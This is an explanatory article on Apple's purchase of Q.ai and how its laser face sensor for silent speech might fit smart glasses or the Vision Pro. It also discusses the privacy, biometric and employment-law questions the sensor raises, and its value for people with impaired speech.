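Accurate input matters more on these glasses than on a phone because they have no keyboard, and no screen for spotting and fixing mistakes. If a phone mishears a name, the owner can see the wrong word and tap it to correct it. Glasses have to read the message aloud, and the owner can't hear some mistakes, such as Siri choosing a friend called Shaun instead of one called Sean.

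AirPods have the same weakness, but people buy them mainly to listen. Apple's plan for the glasses depends on people giving instructions, often in places where others can hear. Wearers can take out their phones instead, but the glasses are meant to make that unnecessary.

UploadVR argues that private text entry will be crucial if smart glasses are ever to replace the smartphone. Apple's first pair can't replace the phone because it depends on one, so it can succeed with much less than full dictation.

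Ordering through an app is a good task for silent speech because the app can turn one long request into a few short questions. When Siri asks "Small, medium or large?", the software has to distinguish three words instead of thousands. But if an order takes four answers and the system reads each one correctly 94% of the time, it gets the whole order right only 78% of the time. At 98% per answer, that rises to 92%.

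Hand gestures could handle some of this. The wide-angle camera that MacRumors described might detect when the wearer raises two fingers to choose the second option or gives a thumbs-up to pay. But the hand would have to be in the camera's view, and the wearer couldn't enter a street name with gestures like these.

### Where a face sensor could sit

Q.ai's European patent covers a version of its laser sensor mounted on a spectacle frame instead of an ear clip. Maizels and colleagues claim a sensing head that a frame holds near the face and that reads the cheek, but the claims leave its exact position open. There are three obvious places:

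| Position | Likely view | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the rim, below the lens | Upper cheek and the area above the mouth | Thin frames have little room |
| Front of the arm, near the hinge | Side of the cheek | The cheekbone may hide the lower face |
| Back of the arm, near the ear | Back of the cheek and the jaw | Hair can block the laser |

The bottom of the rim looks like the best place for the sensor, because hair rarely falls there and most beards don't reach the upper cheek. But the sensor would have to point down the face at a glancing angle. If it sat 1.5 cm in front of the cheek and aimed at skin 4 cm further down, it would collect about 4% as much light as a sensor facing the skin directly from 1.5 cm away, assuming skin scatters light like a matte surface. That is only slightly more than the 3% in the earlier AirPods example, so the glasses would also need either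 a brighter laser or a more sensitive camera.

The sensor's position on the frame would also limit what it could detect. The upper cheek moves when someone smiles or rounds their lips, but the chin and lower jaw, whose movements differ more between many words, would often be out of view. A frame-mounted sensor would therefore probably recognize a short list of commands long before it could handle dictation. Electrodes where the frame touches the head, which Q.ai and Meta both propose in their filings, could supply some of the missing information.

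#### Weight, power and appearance

If the sensor ran all day, the extra battery it needed would weigh more than the sensor itself. No report gives the power use of either the glasses or Q.ai's device, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the glasses use 0.1 watts on average and last nine hours, so the battery holds 0.9 watt-hours. A sensor that used another 0.05 watts all day would cut that to six hours. Restoring the lost three hours would take 0.45 watt-hours of extra battery, which weighs a little over 2 grams at 200 watt-hours per kilogram. If the sensor ran for only an hour a day, the extra battery would weigh a quarter of a gram.

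The camera, laser and processing chip might add another gram, bringing the total to three. That would matter because Google's new glasses weigh only about 41 grams, and most of the weight of any pair rests on the nose and ears. A sensor on one side could also make the frame lopsided.

To save power, Q.ai's inventors propose slowing the camera when the face is still and using several lasers that cover different parts of the face, so that the device can switch on only the useful ones. Gurman reports that the glasses should have longer battery life and more space for sensors than the camera AirPods, which would make them easier to adapt.

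Appearance may be the hardest constraint. TechSpot reports that Apple wants frames as recognizable as AirPods, made from acetate, a material common in expensive eyewear. Even an infrared laser would need a small window in the rim, and slim frames have fewer places to hide one. The sensor's height and angle would differ between the four reported shapes, so Apple would have to test and calibrate each separately. A short arm reaching down towards the mouth would give the sensor a better view, but few people would wear one in social settings.

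The sensor would also create a social problem. It would point at the wearer and record nobody else, but a stranger who saw another dark window on a pair of glasses would reasonably take it for a camera.

### What the Vision Pro already has

The Vision Pro shows apps on two small screens in front of the eyes. Cameras track the eyes and hands, so the wearer can look at a button to highlight it and tap finger and thumb together to press it, with the hand resting in their lap. The headset has to adjust to each person, and Apple's *Create spatial photos from your 2D images* describes saving a recent guest's eye and hand data so the guest can skip the set-up next time.

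Entering text is the Vision Pro's weak point. The wearer can type on a floating virtual keyboard, either by poking the keys or by looking at each one and pinching. Both methods are slow for anything longer than a password, so people who write a lot connect a physical keyboard. Wearers can also dictate, which works well in an empty room but badly on a plane.

Cameras on the underside of the Vision Pro capture the lower face. They help animate the wearer's Persona, a lifelike digital double that appears in video calls because the headset hides the real face. These are ordinary cameras, so they don't measure laser speckle as Q.ai's sensor does, but they do capture the lips, which a sensor aimed at the cheek would miss.

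#### Dictation or better faces

Silent dictation would be easier to use on the Vision Pro than on the glasses because the wearer can see the text. With the best published decoder, a ten-word message contains 1.2 errors on average. If the wearer can look at each wrong word and pick a replacement from a list in three seconds, mouthing and correcting the message takes about eight seconds plus the time to read it, compared with 26 seconds in the earlier example with earbuds. The three seconds is a guess, and the right word won't always be on the list, but a screen still makes the decoder's errors much easier to tolerate.

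The need for silent speech is smaller with the Vision Pro, though, because people mostly use it at home or at a desk, often alone, where they can talk aloud. John Ternus, who became Apple's chief executive in 2026, has praised the headset's use by surgeons, who have their hands full during an operation. Silent speech wouldn't help them much, since they talk to their colleagues anyway and a surgical mask would block the sensor's view of the cheek.

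More accurate animated faces are an easier goal. The software would only have to copy the movement of the skin, not work out the words, so it would work in any language. Small errors would also matter less, because they would make a smile look slightly odd rather than send a message to the wrong person.

But Q.ai's sensor might not improve a Persona much. Its special strength is detecting movements too small to see, and a face on a video call only needs the visible ones. The headset's cameras already capture many of those, and the wearer's voice gives further clues to the shape of the mouth. The laser could help when the cameras have a poor view, for instance of a cheek in shadow. It could also allow a silent video call, in which the wearer mouths the words and the Persona speaks them in a synthetic voice, but that would need accurate silent dictation first.

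### The headset's sales and its successor

The Vision Pro has sold poorly for an Apple product. Apple doesn't publish sales figures for it, but the market research firm IDC estimated that Apple shipped 390,000 headsets in 2024, the first year, and expected only about 45,000 in the last quarter of 2025. At the $3,499 list price, the 2024 shipments would be worth about $1.4 billion, less than most estimates of what Apple paid for Q.ai, so the headset alone could not have justified the purchase. Meta shipped roughly nine times as many AI glasses in the first half of 2026 as Apple shipped headsets in all of 2024.

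Price and weight are the usual explanations. iDrop News' *Apple’s Smart Glasses Reportedly Pushed to Late 2027* calls the Vision Pro bulky and says it weighs 1.5 pounds, or about 680 grams. A three-gram face sensor would add less than half a percent to that.

A successor to the Vision Pro is possible but far from certain. In May 2026 Gurman said Apple had none in active development, according to Yanko Design's *No Vision Pro 2 Before 2028*. In June the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo could see only two projects left in Apple's plans for headsets and glasses, both glasses (iClarified's *Apple Overhauls XR Roadmap, Focuses on Smart Glasses [Kuo]* (2026)). In September Gurman reported that Apple was considering about four designs for a completely new headset, code-named N224.

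AppleInsider's *Apple's smart glasses predicted for 2027, upgraded Apple Vision Pro 2028* (2026) puts the new headset in 2028. That is the optimistic end of Gurman's forecast, which *Apple working on new Vision Pro* (Burkhardt, 2026) gives as late 2028 to early 2029. Gurman also described the project as on "life support", according to the Swiss report *Ternus verteidigt Apple Vision Pro* (Rechsteiner, 2026). Ternus called the Vision Pro "the early days of a long journey" but promised no new model.

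The designs differ mainly in how they reduce weight. One keeps the current shape but uses plastic, titanium or other metals. Another moves the processor and battery into a separate pack, as Meta's VR Glasses do, though senior people at Apple reportedly dislike that idea. Apple has abandoned two earlier attempts, one of which would have relied on a Mac for computing, according to 男子ハック's *Apple、Vision Proの全面刷新を4つの方向で検討 発売は早くても2028年後半か* (2026).

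### Which device, and when

The glasses suit Q.ai's technology better than the Vision Pro does, although the technology would be harder to build into them. They are meant for streets, trains and offices, where speaking aloud is most awkward, and wearers have few other ways to enter a name or an address. They could also sell in much larger numbers, which would spread the cost of developing the sensor over more units. Apple would probably have to start with short commands, because dictation without a screen needs a far lower error rate than any published system has reached.

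Apple's first glasses are unlikely to have a sensor aimed at the cheek. Apple had owned Q.ai for less than ten months when Gurman reported that much of the glasses' hardware was nearly final, and no description of the prototypes mentions such a sensor. A second or third version is more likely to have one.

The Vision Pro could have a simpler form of silent speech sooner. Apple could try to read the wearer's lips with the headset's existing cameras and release the feature as a software update. Q.ai's engineers could apply what they know about turning facial movement into words without using their laser, and their division and the Vision Pro group both report to Srouji. The feature might not work well, since Apple placed those cameras to animate a face, not to distinguish words like "town" and "down". Apple also cut jobs in the Vision Pro group in the summer of 2026, so it may not want to assign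 scarce engineers to a feature for so few customers.

It is unclear whether the headset or the glasses would get Q.ai's laser sensor first. The headset, N224, could arrive in late 2028 at the earliest, and Apple could still cancel it. Apple may have a second pair of glasses ready by then. If Q.ai's sensor takes as long to reach customers as PrimeSense's did, it will arrive more than a year after that date.

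## What a face sensor could reveal about its wearer

A sensor that reads words from movements of the cheek would also record movements unrelated to speech. *Interpreting facial skin movements from light reflections* (Wexler, 2025) lists identity, emotional state, heart rate and breathing among the things Q.ai's software could infer from the same reflected light. In its filings, Q.ai also proposes measuring attention and slow changes in muscle activity. Apple has not announced any of these uses.

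### What the signal might show

| What Q.ai proposes to detect | How it would work | Independent support |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Software compares the way the skin moves, for instance during a passphrase, with stored examples | No published test of this method |
| Emotion | Software matches brief, often invisible expressions with a stored list of feelings | Partial |
| Attention | Software looks for small changes in expression and muscle tone | Weak |
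| Heart rate and breathing | Software picks out small skin movements that repeat with each beat or breath | Plausible, but not shown for an earbud |
| Changes in muscle activity | Software compares today's movements with a baseline from days or years earlier | Plausible for some illnesses |

The inventors suggest that the chance of two people having the same identifying pattern could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million. These figures are targets, not measurements. Apple puts the chance of a random stranger unlocking someone's iPhone with Face ID at less than one in a million. A rate of one in 10,000 might be good enough to check that an earbud is in its owner's ear, but software comparing one wearer with a list of 100,000 people would find about ten false matches.

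Unlike a single Face ID scan, Q.ai's method could check the wearer's identity throughout a transaction. *Using pattern analysis to provide continuous authentication* (Maizels, Wexler and Barliya, 2024) describes doing this and reacting if the facial movements stop matching. That would catch someone who took over halfway through a payment, but it might also lock out an owner whose cheek was numb after dental work.

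The evidence on emotion comes mostly from other sensors. Electrodes on the forehead and cheeks and under the eyes can detect reactions that are too faint to see or that people try to suppress, according to Washington State University's *Facial Electromyography (EMG)*. An earbud could monitor only the cheek. It could probably detect a slight smile, but people also smile out of politeness. *Classifying emotions via analysis of facial physiological response without relying on expressions* instead uses the heartbeat's effect on light from the skin. Neither line of research has shown that a laser in an earbud could identify feelings on a busy street. *Optical Estimation of Facial Muscle Activity for Emotion Detection* calls reliable measurement in uncontrolled conditions a core technical challenge.

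Attention is even harder to define. The inventors imagine scoring a wearer as 80% engaged, 85% pondering and 50% anxious, but it is hard to see how anyone could check the score for pondering.

Measuring heart rate and breathing has a firmer physical basis, because both move the body in a regular rhythm. A resting heart beats only about once a second, so in principle the sensor could record a pulse even at its idle rate of 20 frames a second, while waiting for the wearer to speak. The AirPods Pro 3 already measure heart rate, so measuring it here would be less of a change for their owners than the other items on the list.

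Facial movement and heart rhythm can also change together. Rutgers' *Tracking Tiny Facial Movements Could Offer a New Way to Measure Pain* describes a study of 45 adults in which researchers applied brief, painful pressure and found that spikes in tiny facial movements accompanied irregular heart rhythms. But the researchers measured heart rhythm separately, and the clearest facial changes were around the eyes, outside the view of a sensor in an AirPods stem.

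For longer-term changes, the inventors suggest looking for signs of stroke, Bell's palsy (a sudden weakness of the facial muscles) and Parkinson's disease. The idea is reasonable, since doctors already treat a drooping face as a warning sign of stroke. But one earbud monitors only one side of the face, and droop is easiest to recognize by comparing both. A daily check that was right 99% of the time for healthy people would also give each of them three or four false warnings a year.

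### Why this isn't mind reading

The sensor detects movement of the skin, so it cannot detect a thought that causes no movement. Some coverage of the deal nevertheless described the technology as a way to read thoughts. Ynet's *The silent breakthrough* suggested that people might control Apple's devices "possibly even through thought", and Ava's *Apple's $2B Bet to Skin Read*, a blog post from a captioning company, used the phrase "facial mind reader".

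Q.ai claims to detect words before the wearer voices them, and proposes using this for early translation. The inventors estimate that the face starts to move 0.1 to 0.5 seconds before the voice starts. The software would be detecting a word that the body had already started to produce.

The wearer may still change their mind before speaking. Q.ai proposes playing the word in the wearer's ear at least 20 milliseconds before they say it, so that they can stop. People take roughly 150 to 200 milliseconds to react to a sound, so a 20-millisecond warning would be too short. The filings also mention leads of up to 350 milliseconds, which might give a quick person time to stop.

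Facial movements can still reveal some of what happens in the brain. Neuroscience News reported in 2025 that researchers could use mice's facial movements to identify which strategy the animals were using to solve a problem, about as well as they could from neural activity. Distinguishing a few strategies in a controlled task is much simpler than reading a private sentence, but the result is a reason not to dismiss the concern altogether.

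### Unsent words, unwanted inferences and stored data

Suppose a man finishes a call with his manager and silently mouths an insult. He has formed real words that he doesn't want anyone to receive. Q.ai's inventors anticipated this problem and give profanity as an example. Their software interprets only movements above a certain strength and ignores weaker ones. That might filter out idle muttering, but it might not filter out insults, which people tend to mouth with some energy.

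Even a good filter would let some words through, just as a good detector would sometimes start Siri by mistake. Asking for confirmation would stop the software from sending those words but not from storing them, and the inventors propose recording unvoiced words for later use.

Emotional and medical inferences raise a different problem, because the wearer may not know the software is making them. Q.ai's filings describe detecting a person's reaction to an advertisement and then offering a coupon. In another example, the software detects that a social media post has excited the wearer far more than usual and reposts it for them. The inventors also suggest that small expressions could show whether someone is lying.

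Lie detection shows how much harm inaccurate inferences could do. Suppose one answer in 100 is a lie and the software judges 90% of both lies and honest answers correctly. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag nine of the ten lies but also 99 honest answers, so more than nine in ten accusations would be false. There is still commercial interest in such inferences. *Optical Estimation of Facial Muscle Activity for Emotion Detection* mentions recruitment and creditworthiness as possible uses.

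Storing the data creates a further risk, even if every inference is correct and the wearer agreed to it. The company holding it could suffer a breach or change its policy. An employer could demand access to the records, and police could obtain them with a warrant.

Governments are already interested in related technology. *How AI uses micro-vibrations on the face to detect emotions*, from the Singapore government's security technology agency, HTX, describes a trial in which staff pointed a camera at people arriving at an event to read their emotions. They didn't need to wear anything, so better privacy settings on earbuds would not have protected them. Ynet reports that Israel's defence ministry is also working on silent speech, but for communication between soldiers, using electrodes on the face.

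### When an employer issues the earbuds

Suppose a company with call centres in Dublin and Chicago gives its staff earbuds with a face sensor. The earbuds clean up call audio and let agents silently look up a customer's order. They also confirm who is wearing them, measure heart rate and show supervisors a score for each agent's anger and attention.

The anger score would almost certainly be illegal in Dublin. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the nearly identical example of a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger. It also lists AI that monitors the attention of students or teachers, so the attention score would probably be illegal too.

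One reason for the ban is that the technology is unreliable. The law's preamble refers to its "limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability", as quoted in Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025).

A weak point of the ban is that it doesn't cover physical states such as pain and fatigue. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) gives the example of a system that warns a tired pilot or driver. But a slack cheek could mean that an agent is either tired or bored. The company could rename its attention score a fatigue score, and a regulator would have to examine the software to find out what the score measured.

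Silent speech itself might fall under the ban. The law firm Freshfields says the European Commission interprets the ban as also covering inferred intentions, and Q.ai's sensor is meant to detect that someone intends to speak. A regulator is unlikely to treat that as emotion recognition, since it serves the same purpose as pressing a button. A system that used the same signal to predict which agents were about to lose their temper would be much harder to defend.

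The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They postponed the rules for high-risk AI in areas such as biometrics and employment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and added bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists no change to the emotion ban, so the delay doesn't excuse the company's anger score. Outside workplaces and schools, however, emotion recognition is generally legal, and a shopping app that scored its users' reactions would not face the high-risk rules until December 2027.

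The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, would cover the other features. It gives extra protection to health data, such as heart rate, and to biometric data used to identify a person. An employer needs a specific legal ground to use either. Explicit consent is one, but European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer's request. The company would find it hard to justify using earbuds to check identity if a password would do. It would also need a good reason to keep words that agents mouthed but never sent.

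The main biometric law in Chicago, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, doesn't ban emotion recognition. It requires a company to explain in writing what biometric data it collects, get a signed release before collecting it, and publish a schedule for deleting it. An employer can make signing the release a condition of the job, so an agent in Chicago would have less power to refuse than one in Dublin.

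The Illinois law may not cover Q.ai's sensor. It applies to fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of "hand or face geometry", but doesn't list heart rate. The sensor records how the skin moves, not the shape of the face, so a court would have to decide whether that counts as face geometry. The company's identity check is the feature most likely to qualify.

If the law did apply, employees could sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. An amendment in August 2024 stopped them from claiming separately for every repeated scan, such as one at each login. With 500 agents in Chicago, the company might owe $500,000 for negligence or $2.5 million for recklessness.

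### What on-device processing would prevent

Apple already has a model for protecting this kind of data. Face ID turns a scan of the face into a mathematical description, which the iPhone encrypts and keeps in a separate part of its processor called the Secure Enclave. Apple says the data doesn't leave the device. Apps receive only the result of the match. This design helped Apple in *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), in which an Illinois appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim under the state's biometric law because users kept the data on their own devices and controlled it.

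Apple could store the pattern that identifies an earbud's wearer in the same way. Words are harder to protect because they have to be sent somewhere to be useful. Even if Apple kept the raw skin signal on the phone, an app that sends a silent message would still have to receive the text, and Siri's hardest requests would still go to a data centre.

Q.ai's filings do not specify whether the earbud, the phone or a server would do the decoding. Apple's Private Cloud Compute system runs on servers, so data sent to it leaves the phone, although Apple designed the system not to keep users' data. Ava misunderstands this in expecting Apple to cite the system as evidence that biometric data never leaves the device.

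| Safeguard | What it would prevent | What it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding on the earbud or phone | One breach exposing the skin signals of millions of users | The software acting on words the wearer didn't mean to send |
| Storing identity data as Face ID does | Apps copying the pattern that identifies the wearer | Apps keeping the words they receive |
| Deleting raw signals immediately | Someone searching old recordings for signs of illness | Inferences that software made before the deletion |
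| Blocking apps from the raw signal | An employer's app calculating its own anger score | Apple adding an emotion feature later |

The last safeguard would matter most for the call centre agents. On-device processing alone wouldn't help them much if their employer managed the phone and could install an app that reported the results. A physical switch that turned off the laser would be even stronger, since the sensor might otherwise keep recording a pulse while idle.

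### People with impaired speech

People with dysarthria, whose weak or poorly controlled muscles make their speech hard to understand, would gain far more from this technology than a commuter who wants to send a private text. Strokes, Parkinson's disease and ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerves controlling movement, can all cause dysarthria. Q.ai's inventors propose software that learns how a person's face moves for each word, then produces the word in a clear synthetic voice. If someone always slurs "water" in the same way, the software only needs to recognize that movement, even if it is far from the usual one.

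Luigi Occhipinti, who led the Cambridge choker research, told Ava that Apple's investment "confirms the importance" of silent speech technology for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. He works in the field and Ava sells captioning, so neither is neutral, but the medical need is real. Ava also cites his group's research on a throat sensor for stroke patients with dysarthria. That sensor touches the skin, so its results don't show how well Q.ai's laser would work for the same patients.

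The technology would also have limits for the people who need it most. The threshold that screens out idle muttering could also screen out the intended words of someone with weak facial muscles. They would need a lower threshold, which would let through more unintended words. As ALS progresses, the face may eventually move too little for any skin sensor to read.

People who are losing their speech would also have to give up more privacy than other users. A system that adapts to their failing speech has to keep a detailed record of how their muscles change, which could reveal a great deal to an insurer or employer. Deleting every signal immediately could make the device less useful to these users, so secure storage under their own control would be a better safeguard.
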